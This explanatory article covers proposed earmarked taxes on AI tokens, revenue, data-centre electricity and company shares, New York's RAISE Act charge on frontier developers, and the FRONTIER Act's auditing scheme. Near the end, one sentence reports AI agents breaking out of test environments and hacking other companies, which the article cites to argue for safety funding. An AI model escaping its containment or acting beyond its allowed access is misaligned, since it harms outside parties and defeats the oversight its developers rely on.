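# Earmarked taxes on AI compute and AI use to pay for safety, oversight and harm

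## What an earmarked AI levy is

An earmarked AI levy is a tax on artificial intelligence whose revenue is reserved by law for a stated purpose. A government could tax the chips that run AI models, the electricity those chips use, customers' use of the models or the money AI companies make. The revenue could support people who lose their jobs, fund public oversight of AI companies or research into AI safety, or pay writers and artists whose work was used to train the models. Politicians and business leaders first proposed such levies in speeches, plans and opinion articles. In June 2026, members of the United States Congress began introducing them as bills.

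### Compute, training and tokens

"Compute" is the industry's word for the computing power used to build and run AI models. Specialised chips provide it, mostly in large data centres.

A developer trains a model by running a very large amount of text and other data through it and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Most training happens before the product goes on sale, and engineers can measure it by counting arithmetic operations. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, counts a company as providing AI services if it develops or sells a model that took at least 10²⁵ (a one followed by 25 zeros) operations to train. The Treasury would adjust that figure every year as training methods change.

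Running a trained model to answer a customer's question takes far less computation than training it, but the total grows with use. A tax on training would fall on a small number of companies, largely before they had sold anything, while a tax on running models would rise with sales. A company that trained a huge model and gave it away would owe a lot under a training tax but perhaps nothing under a tax on running models.

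A token is a small unit of text or other data, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or produces. AI companies already count tokens to work out what to charge their largest customers, as Representative Greg Casar pointed out in The American Prospect. A token tax would use the same count. Legislators can set the tax as a percentage of the tokens' value or as a fixed amount per token.

Suppose a company sells a million tokens for $10. A 2% tax on their value would be 20 cents. A tax of a tenth of a cent per token would be $1,000, a hundred times the price. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data without naming the fraction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the tax would be trivial or prohibitive.

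### How an earmarked tax differs from other charges

*The Earmarking of Government Revenue* (McCleary, 1991), a review of World Bank experience, defines earmarking as assigning revenue from specific taxes to specific government activities, generally through a statute or a constitutional clause. British writers call a tax earmarked in this way a hypothecated tax. Earmarking, at least in its pure form, aims to shield one kind of spending from yearly political bargaining. Once a tax is earmarked, the revenue it raises determines how much is spent on the activity.

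Governments also collect money in other ways that are easy to confuse with this:

- a general tax pays into the general fund, the common pool that finances most public spending, and no purpose has a prior claim on it;
- a regulatory fee makes regulated firms pay for their own supervision. Some laws call it an assessment, and New York's charge on AI developers belongs here;
- a fine punishes a breach of the law, so a company that complies owes nothing;
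- a corrective tax raises the price of something harmful so that people do less of it. It has that effect when the taxpayer pays, whatever the government then does with the revenue.

A levy can be both earmarked and corrective. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the Office of Rep. Greg Casar gave two reasons for his token tax: it would pay for public jobs, and it would help cancel the tax advantage that companies gain when they automate a job. These aims can conflict. If the tax persuades employers to keep their staff, they buy fewer tokens and the jobs programme receives less money, although fewer people would then need it.

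Economists disagree about whether governments should earmark taxes at all. In favour, McCleary wrote that voters may accept a tax when they know what it will pay for, and that a programme with its own income can plan ahead and finish projects sooner. Critics say that the money keeps flowing after the need has passed, that legislators lose the freedom to move it, and that earmarked spending often escapes the scrutiny other budgets receive. McCleary sided mostly with the critics after examining highway funds, local taxes on property improvements, and the extensive earmarking in Turkey and Colombia. None of those cases involved a new and fast-growing industry, but the accounts work in much the same way.

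### Four types of earmarking

McCleary sorted earmarking by whether the tax is specific or general and whether the use is specific or broad:

- specific tax, specific use: petrol taxes that pay for highways;
- specific tax, broad use: taxes on tobacco and alcohol that finance social programmes;
- general tax, specific use: a fixed percentage of all government revenue for education;
- general tax, general use: a national government that shares its revenue with local ones.

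Casar's bill pairs a specific tax with a specific use, since a tax on tokens or AI revenue would pay for a jobs programme. Sanders's bill also has a specific tax, which companies would pay in shares, but its use is broad. Congress could spend the proceeds on direct payments to the public, health care, education, housing and the environment. Representative Andrea Salinas's tax on data centres' electricity is harder to classify. Each fifth of the revenue has a specific use, but the uses range from land conservation to highways, and most have no close tie to AI.

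An AI levy doesn't fall under any of the types that start from a general tax, because a levy on AI is by definition a specific tax. But a legislature that wanted to guarantee money for AI safety research could instead reserve a small share of all tax revenue for it, without changing what AI companies owe.

McCleary also distinguished strong earmarking from weak. Earmarking is strong when the people who pay are clearly the people who benefit, as with drivers and roads, because their payments then roughly match how much of the service they want. A liquor tax for schools is weak earmarking because liquor sales are unrelated to how much a country should spend on education. The AI bills are also weak in this sense, since AI companies would pay, other people would benefit, and the number of tokens sold is not a measure of how many public jobs a country needs. Casar's bill partly addresses this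 with a tax rate that rises with unemployment.

### How a trust fund works

Most of these bills would put the money in a fund. A U.S. federal trust fund is a separate Treasury account that receives earmarked revenue and may pay only for the purposes the law lists. For example, Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity and divide the revenue equally among five funds, of which only the Energy Technology Trust Fund would be new.

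For example, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts continuously for a year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and owes $8.76 million. The operator pays the Treasury, where the money joins the rest of the government's cash. The Treasury then credits the new fund with an amount "equivalent to" one fifth of the tax, about $1.75 million. This credit is a bookkeeping entry, and no particular dollars are set aside. The bill makes it available only "as provided by appropriation Acts", so Congress has to vote a second time before anyone can spend it, and it can only cover the cost of energy loan guarantees.

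In the meantime, the Treasury uses the cash for whatever bills fall due. Under the general rules for these funds, it invests any balance not needed immediately in the government's own interest-bearing debt. The balance is therefore a legal claim on the government for the amount the fund may draw. When the fund draws on it, the Treasury has to find the money from that year's taxes or new borrowing. The claim gives the purpose a standing it would lack in the general fund, but a later Congress can amend the law behind it.

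Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would start with a $30 billion appropriation before any tax revenue arrived, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The fund would repay the Treasury over time.

Sanders's fund is the exception, because it would hold real assets: shares in private companies, whose value would rise and fall with the companies' fortunes. Each covered company would issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of it, and a seven-member commission would vote those shares. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, but doesn't require the fund to sell shares to raise the money. If the companies paid no dividends, there would be no cash to spend unless the commission chose to sell shares.

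### What a government could tax

A tax base is what a government taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts 34 possible taxes into six groups, including taxes on data centres, chips, AI companies and their products, and automation by employers. Many of these taxes need no earmark. The table gives the bases that matter most for earmarked levies. Its list of payers largely follows Ramzanali, and the starting rates for Casar's bill come from *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

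| Tax base | What the tax counts | Who would pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI chips and other computer equipment | Data centre operators; chip importers and exporters | Tariff or export fee on AI chips |
| Electricity | Kilowatt-hours a data centre uses | Data centre operators | Salinas: 1 cent per kilowatt-hour |
| Training compute | Operations it takes to train a model | Developers of large models | Sanders: a threshold for coverage, not the base |
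| Tokens | Number or value of tokens | AI companies; business users | Casar: from 2% of value |
| AI revenue | Sales of AI products and services | AI companies; business users | Casar: from 3%, where this yields more than the token tax |
| Profits | Earnings above a set level | Profitable AI companies | Kelly: tax on "excess profits" |
| Company shares | New shares in the company | Existing shareholders, whose stake shrinks | Sanders: half of each company |

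The company that pays the tax may not bear its cost. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours simpler and broader taxes, told Bloomberg Government that consumers would pay for an AI excise tax through higher prices. The choice of tax base also affects when companies start paying. Ramzanali noted in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not profitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax. A tax on profits would have collected nothing from them at that point, while a tax on tokens or revenue would have applied from the first sale.

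### From the robot tax to bills in Congress

ITIF, a technology think tank that opposes taxing AI compute, traced the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal for a tax on robots in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026). Gates and his allies argued that robots would displace workers and that governments would have to replace the lost tax on those workers' wages. The United States does rely heavily on taxing labour, which Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026) put at about three quarters of federal tax revenue. Bloomberg Government reported that the Congressional Budget Office expected payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes to raise $404 billion.

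The proposals stayed vague for some time. In 2024 Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called for a Europe-wide tax on AI but admitted that he was unsure how to charge it. Kelly published a plan for his fund in autumn 2025 without settling whether the companies' contribution would be a tax. On 18 May 2026, still nobody had formally introduced AI tax legislation in Congress, according to Bloomberg Government.

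That changed within weeks. Sanders introduced his bill in June. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would tie its funding to AI infrastructure and expressly avoid a direct tax on AI use. Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 6 August. On the same day, the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposed an excise tax on data centres. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, was still asking for comments on how to spend the revenue. Salinas's bill came days later and Kelly's on 24 September. Gates, meanwhile, had returned to the subject, calling for a tax on AI tokens as well as robots.

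Some of the interest came from the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, though he acknowledged it was against his economic interest. Opinion did not split cleanly along party lines. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quoted one Republican senator, Mike Rounds, who feared that a tax would push development abroad, and another, Josh Hawley, who called the effort "not bad". Still, neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor in late September. Both are best read as statements of what their sponsors want, and are some way from becoming law.

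### Three views of the levy

Supporters of bills like Casar's want to tax AI use and spend the money on the people AI harms. They expect AI to move income from workers to the owners of AI companies, and they think the money for people who lose out should come from those companies.

Supporters of developer charges want the companies that train the most capable models to pay for public oversight and safety research, much as banks help pay for bank supervision.

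Opponents of special AI taxes prefer broader ones, though they disagree about which. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, argued against designing taxes around extreme AI scenarios and favoured a shift towards taxing consumption in general. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complained that legislators were asking which tax to impose before deciding what it should achieve. By Leddy's account, they would prefer a broad revision of how the country taxes capital. Korinek and Lockwood are closer to the supporters of special AI taxes. They reject taxes on compute, which they class with taxes on productive equipment, but would accept a token tax on consumers' own use of AI, provided businesses buying AI as an input were exempt.

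## The case for taxing AI use to help those it harms

Supporters of a levy on AI use begin with job losses that may be coming and ask who should pay for them. At its strongest, their argument runs like this:

1. AI may replace many workers within a few years, faster than those workers can find other jobs.
2. The companies that sell AI will gain from this, and so will the businesses that buy it to save on wages.
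3. The tax system already favours machines over employees, so businesses will replace some workers only because of the tax saving.
4. Sales of AI will grow as it replaces workers, so a tax on those sales will raise the most when the most people need help.
5. Governments should therefore tax AI use and reserve the money for people who lose their jobs.

A person can accept the conclusion without being sure that mass unemployment is coming. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, hoped that the forecasts were wrong but thought it better to prepare for a crisis that never arrives than to be caught unprepared.

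### Job losses and profits so far

Blake (2026) noted in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that AI had not caused widespread unemployment by late October 2026. Casar relied on industry predictions, including Amodei's warning of unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression within five years.

Employers themselves also cite AI when they announce layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced layoffs, reported in May 2026 that AI was the reason employers gave most often for the second month running. They blamed it for 21,490 job cuts, about a quarter of that month's total, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. These figures are weak evidence of what AI can do, because an employer may prefer blaming AI to admitting that sales are poor. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI spending, whether or not AI can do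 the work.

The profits are easier to find, though many go to companies that don't mainly sell AI models. Ramzanali pointed to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which profit from selling AI infrastructure or from products that distribute AI. Together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Microsoft's effective tax rate was 2.4% and Alphabet's 7.9%, against a standard corporate rate of 21%. A token tax would reach Microsoft's and Alphabet's sales of AI services but not Nvidia's sales of chips, which is one reason some supporters also want to tax data centres or advertising.

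### Does the tax system favour machines?

The main evidence that the US tax code favours automation is older than the current AI boom. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) compared the taxes on employing people with the taxes on investing in equipment, software and buildings. Brown, writing for MIT's business school, reported the paper's average tax rates as 25% for labour over several decades and 5% for capital in the 2000s and 2010s. The capital rate had been about 15% in the 1990s, according to the Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*. Brookings' summary of the research, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, put the labour rate higher, at more than 28.5%. Part of the gap between the labour and capital rates comes from bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct much of the cost of equipment immediately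 instead of over the equipment's useful life.

A tax gap like this can lead a business to automate a job that a person would do more cheaply. Suppose a worker would do a job for $50,000 a year and a machine would do it for $52,000. The employer's 7.65% share of Social Security and Medicare taxes raises the worker's cost to $53,825. The employer therefore buys the machine, even though the worker would cost less without the tax.

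Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of labour and capital taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and workers' share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by between 1.14% and 1.96%. They favoured an extra tax on automation only alongside the more modest reforms, because the last tasks businesses automate add little to productivity but still put people out of work.

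Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy* rejects the premise. It argues that businesses can deduct everything they pay their workers but can't always deduct other costs in full. That is a fair point about the corporate income tax, although Leddy listed 100% bonus depreciation among the incentives open to data centres, which lets their owners write off qualifying equipment at once. But Casar's complaint is mainly about payroll taxes. Employers pay these on wages and pay nothing similar on software, and the deduction for wages doesn't change that.

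The 2020 estimates support AI taxes only in part. AI bought by the token is a service, so a business generally deducts the cost in the same year, as it does with wages. Bonus depreciation helps the owner of the data centre, and the customer benefits only if prices fall. However, businesses still pay payroll tax on wages and not on AI purchases. Acemoglu and colleagues also had in mind a tax on automation that replaces workers, whereas a token tax would fall just as heavily on a nurse who uses AI to write up notes and keeps her job.

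The proposed rates would not close the gap either. Suppose a business replaces an employee on $60,000 with $20,000 worth of AI services. It saves $4,590 in payroll taxes. If the AI company passes on the full tax, a 3% rate would cost the business $600 and a 10% rate would cost it $2,000. The rate would have to be about 23% to cancel the saving, and higher still as AI gets cheaper. A 2% or 3% tax would do far more to raise money than to save jobs.

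### Why tax use and not profits?

Many economists would rather tax the profits companies make from AI than the AI that businesses buy. When The New York Times raised this objection in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar replied that AI use would grow along with unemployment, whereas a company's profits might have nothing to do with AI.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is good for the economy as a whole, and examines which taxes would prevent this. In the model, a tax on profits doesn't change how much firms automate. A firm with profit π and tax rate *t* keeps (1 − *t*)π whichever option it chooses, so the most profitable option before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

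A hypothetical firm with 100 tasks would earn $10 million by automating 40 of them and $11 million by automating 60. A 25% profits tax would leave it with $7.5 million or $8.25 million, so it would still automate 60. A charge of $60,000 per automated task would instead leave it with $7.6 million or $7.4 million, so it would automate only 40.

In the same model, giving everyone an unconditional payment doesn't change what firms do either. Insurance for displaced workers reduces the damage from each layoff, but it does so whatever tax pays for it. The model therefore supports a charge on automation more strongly than it supports earmarking.

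A token tax also only roughly matches the charge in the model, because it counts the AI a business buys and not the tasks the AI takes away from people. For the same reason, the claim that revenue would rise with the harm may not hold. Sales could grow quickly because people find new uses for AI while employment holds up, or prices could fall so far that businesses replace many workers while spending little.

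### Why reserve the money?

A government could tax AI and still pay for unemployment benefits out of the general fund. The classic argument for tying a tax to specific spending comes from The Economics of Earmarked Taxes (1963) by James Buchanan, an economist who later won the Nobel prize. He compared general taxation to a shop that sells its goods only as a bundle. A voter who would pay more for retraining but not for highways can't choose that when one tax pays for both. If each service has its own tax, voters can compare its cost to them with its benefits and choose more or less of it.

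Shughart and Smith, in *The broken bridge of public finance*, traced this idea to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Wicksell wanted every spending proposal to come with its own source of revenue and to pass unanimously, or at least by much more than a simple majority. If a vote must be unanimous, the people who gain have to offer the people who lose enough to win their consent. Under majority rule, most voters can give themselves a service and make a minority pay for it. Shughart and Smith argued that this is how earmarked taxes have worked in practice, with taxes on sugary drinks as their main example. They also thought that earmarks often hide the use of the money for something else.

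AI levies are open to the same criticism. Ramzanali cited a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In another poll, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to help workers. Respondents were mostly approving a tax on somebody else. If AI companies pass the tax on, many of those voters will pay it through higher prices without noticing.

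Buchanan's argument would apply better to this tax if it appeared as a separate line on the customer's bill. Otherwise, the main reason to reserve the money is to keep it from being spent on something else before displaced workers need it.

### Casar's bill

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a yearly tax on certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that other products build on. A company would owe either a token tax starting at 2% or a revenue tax starting at 3%, whichever is higher. The revenue used for the tax would include some dealings with related companies.

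Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise when it is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. It exempts some research and nonprofit uses. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Transactions would become taxable a year after the bill became law.

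For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company that runs the model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar.

All of the revenue would go to a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. Casar modelled the agency on the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of people during the Great Depression. It would award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, nonprofits and others to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and local news. The bill sets conditions for the jobs:

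- they must be full-time, with at least 30 hours of work a week;
- a human being must carry out the main duties;
- health coverage must be comparable to that of federal employees;
- workers must get at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave.

Up to 20% of the fund each year could pay for training. Casar kept this share small on purpose. He told The New York Times that relying on training alone during mass unemployment would be "like offering swimming lessons on the Titanic".

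The bill also authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. The findings could help determine how much harm there is to pay for, but they would arrive after the tax had started.

Casar's plan changed between May and August. In his article he wanted to tax AI computing power as well as tokens, and to charge big corporations a higher rate than individuals. He also suggested adjusting the rate until the programme created jobs as fast as AI removed them. His precedent was the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone service for poorer households and resets its charge every quarter. The bill instead links the rate to unemployment, so the tax can rise whether or not AI caused the job losses.

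Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said that the tax would raise little if the predictions of mass job loss were wrong. That doesn't follow, because a 3% tax raises $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, even if nobody has lost a job.

### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would put three new taxes on the largest technology companies, covering digital advertising revenue, AI use (measured by the data generated), and the "excess profits" of AI firms. The advertising tax would also reach companies that profit from AI but sell little of it directly. However, it is less closely linked to job losses, since advertising revenue can grow for many other reasons.

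The bill's $30 billion start-up appropriation would make money available before the new taxes bring in much revenue, in case layoffs come first. But the fund has to repay the Treasury, so the appropriation doesn't add to the total. Roll Call asked Kelly's office how much the taxes would raise each year and got no immediate answer, so it is hard to say how long repayment would take or how much would be left for workers in the meantime.

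The money would help raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's previous wage for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750. The bill would also pay for small-business programmes and for paid placements leading to jobs that depend on human judgment, trust and physical presence. A council of AI experts, including some from labour and higher education, would oversee the fund.

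Kelly's supporters made a moral argument. Al Sharpton, the civil rights leader, said companies that profit from AI have an obligation to the workers it displaces. Jason Goldman, a former White House official who had built internet platforms, said policy on those platforms came years after the damage, and he wanted protections in place sooner with AI.

### Weinberg, Amodei and other proposals

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, made the simplest proposal in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. He suggested a 10% surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, which the leading AI companies would probably collect. The money would go into a "lockbox", a fund outside the normal budget that the law reserves for displaced workers. Congress would decide later how to help them.

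He chose 10% to roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes. That is a little high, since employers pay 7.65% for Social Security and Medicare, though they also pay for unemployment insurance. His own company, DuckDuckGo, buys AI services, so it would have to pay the tax.

Amodei suggested his 3% tax to Axios in 2025, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Osmonbekov quoted him as saying that the government could see the money "redistributed in some way", which doesn't specify who would receive it. His rate matches the revenue rate in Casar's bill, but he didn't draft a law.

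Several other politicians have made less detailed proposals:

- Ron Wyden would tax the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres. He wants direct help for people harmed by AI to be a priority. In October he also introduced a bill to strengthen unemployment insurance, with benefits lasting up to 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%.
- Senator Elizabeth Warren would start with a tax on the energy data centres use and invest the proceeds in workers. She has left room for larger taxes later.
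- Tom Steyer's token tax would pay into a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund for California. Part of the money would provide jobs in health care, housing construction and energy for people displaced by AI. He said that California would be the first major economy to guarantee such people a job.
- Mallory McMorrow, a candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a token tax on companies' commercial use of AI, which she described as a modest fee.

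### Sanders's tax in shares

Sanders's bill would give the government stock in the companies it taxes. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity* quoted him as saying that their stock was "far more valuable" than their profits. Under the bill, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, and an investor's 10% stake would fall to 5%. If the company was worth $200 billion, the government's fund would hold $100 billion in shares, and Congress could spend up to $5 billion a year, minus running costs.

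Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but under the U.S. Senate text, a company that later issues shares, including to its own employees, would also have to issue a matching number to the government. Osmonbekov named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets, but the text covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. Some companies would first have to separate their AI business from the rest.

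Casar wants money for people who lose their jobs. Sanders says everyone is owed a share, including people whose jobs are safe, because AI companies built their models from the whole population's writing, art and conversation. His bill cites Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil revenue. Payments of this kind can be generous but unreliable. Alaska's dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

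Sanders also wants the public to have power inside the companies. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the scholars who proposed the idea, counts a public voice in AI firms among the tax's main benefits. The government's representatives on company boards would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests. That could protect workers better than a cheque after a layoff, but it could also lower the value of the shares that pay for the cheques.

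### Where supporters disagree

The deepest disagreement is over whether to decide now how to spend the money. Weinberg thinks it is too early to decide, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose the most jobs, or when. A programme designed today might suit office workers, but most layoffs could turn out to be among drivers. Collecting the tax first would also build a reserve while AI companies are growing and most people still have work.

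Casar would start with a small programme and let it grow. An agency that already has staff, rules and experience of awarding grants can expand faster than one that Congress must create during a crisis. Ramzanali made a similar point in support of the bill, calling for the country to "design, debate, and prototype" a jobs programme now.

Weinberg's plan also gives up the benefit Buchanan saw in earmarking, because voters can't compare the cost of a service with its value if nobody has decided what the service is. A large unspent balance would tempt later Congresses, which could change the law that protects it. On the other hand, a detailed programme creates groups that depend on it and will defend it even if it turns out to be the wrong one.

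A reasonable compromise would be to specify who the money is for and some basic form of help, such as longer unemployment benefits, and leave the rest open. Kelly's bill comes close to this, with a guaranteed benefit level and broader grants. Sanders lets Congress choose each year from a list so broad that displaced workers might get no more than anyone else.

Supporters also disagree about whether to give people cash. Casar called a small universal basic income "dystopic" and said that Americans want to work. Sanders would include direct payments to the public. The two plans suit different people, because a jobs programme does little for someone too ill to work and a modest yearly payment doesn't replace a salary.

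Casar and Warner also disagree on whether the tax should slow AI down. Casar described slower adoption by big companies as "a feature as much as a bug", because it would give workers more time to adapt. Warner's bill in the U.S. Senate avoids a direct tax on AI use and describes its fund as temporary. If Casar is right that delay helps workers, Warner's approach gives up part of that benefit. But Casar's tax would slow down something that helps workers if AI mostly makes them more productive.

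## The case for charging developers for oversight and safety research

Casar and Kelly want AI companies to pay for help after people lose their jobs. Other supporters of levies want to spend the money earlier, on supervising what developers build and on research to make it safer. They argue that a company whose product needs supervision should pay for that supervision, and that companies left to themselves will spend too little on safety research because most of the benefit goes to other people.

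These arguments support different charges. A legislature can calculate a supervision fee from the regulator's budget. Safety research has no obvious budget, and a company that pays for it may get nothing specific in return, so a charge for research is closer to a tax.

### New York's charge on developers

New York already has a supervision charge in law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and makes "large frontier developers" pay for the office that oversees them. A company is one of these if it meets two conditions:

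- it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run;
- it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so a Californian developer can't avoid the charge by having no office in the state. Companies that only use or build products on other developers' models owe nothing, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide to the Act by the law firm DWT. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research.

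The Act divides the office's costs among these developers "in pro rata shares". That means in proportion, but the Act doesn't say in proportion to what. The choice could matter a great deal. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and three developers have to pay for it:

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $3.33 million | $9.35 million |
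| B | $20 billion | $3.33 million | $620,000 |
| C | $1 billion | $3.33 million | $31,000 |

Splitting the bill equally would be hard on the smallest company. Dividing it by total revenue would charge a conglomerate more because of its advertising or shopping business, which has little to do with how much supervision its models need. The state could also use AI revenue or the number of models each company runs, though a company could change its model count by splitting or merging models more easily than it could hide sales. The New York Department of Financial Services, which houses the new office, has long charged banks and insurers for their own supervision, so it has experience with this kind of billing.

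A developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed its registration and paid its share. The financial penalties are much weaker. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register or to correct false information, and lets the office recover unpaid charges. A year of these penalties comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the charge covers.

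### What the New York office will do

The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul named its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Registration opened on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

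From January, developers must report serious safety incidents to the office within 72 hours of learning of them. Large developers must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they agree another schedule. The public will not see these reports. The office can pass them to other agencies, write further rules and recommend changes to the law. From 2028, it will also publish its own yearly report.

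These are mostly the duties of a records office with some expert staff. The Act doesn't require the office to test models, and developers don't need its approval to release them. To penalize a developer for breaking the main rules, the state attorney general, Letitia James, has to sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. She announced a dedicated AI unit for this in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

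The charge therefore covers a fairly small job, since it may be used only to administer the Act and not for general safety research. New York is paying for research separately. News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) reports that in November the state launched a centre at Binghamton University to test powerful AI systems. The centre will use computing power from the state's Empire AI programme. Chip Dispatch put the centre's funding at $55 million. A legislature that wanted developers to pay for such a centre would have to widen the charge or pass another one.

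### What a federal law would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require large developers to register with the Department of Commerce and pay a fee to fund oversight. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as New York but counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a well-funded company with few sales, which New York's revenue test would miss.

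The fee would cover only the cost of running the register. The department would also have to write safety rules, review incident reports, license private inspectors and, in an emergency, order a developer to suspend a model. The bill doesn't make developers pay for that work, so Congress would have to fund it from the general budget.

Developers would instead pay private inspectors directly. Each large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". That organization would judge whether the plan was good enough and report at least every six months.

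The bill includes rules to keep these inspectors independent. A developer couldn't make an inspector's fee depend on the result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The department could revoke an inspector's licence, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the inspectors were independent of the industry. But the developer would still choose the inspector, so an inspector who wanted to be hired again would have a reason to please the developer.

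There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the improvement can't all be attributed to the central pool. Still, a levy on developers could pay for such a pool, and the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent.

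The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It lists registration among the requirements it covers. If it became law, New York could lose both its charge and most of the duties the charge pays for. The Trump administration has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and DWT named New York's law as a likely target.

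### Why companies underfund safety research

Suppose a new method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of ten developers $3 million. No single developer would pay $10 million to save $3 million, even though the ten together would save $30 million. A levy of $1 million on each developer would pay for the research and leave each of them $2 million better off. Economists call such a method a public good, because once it exists everyone can use it, including those who didn't pay.

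The example leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. Spangler reported several cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. Those companies had no say in how much the developers spent on preventing this. A large enough disaster would also cost more than the developer was worth, so the threat of being sued wouldn't make the developer account for the full cost.

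Competition adds to the problem. In September, executives of several major AI companies called for an industry-wide slowdown. A company may believe that everyone is moving too fast and still expect to lose customers if it slows down alone.

The argument doesn't apply to all safety work. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, so developers already have a reason to research both. A levy would add more by paying for work that a single company can't easily profit from, such as independent tests that all developers could use or studies of risks that make a company's own product look bad.

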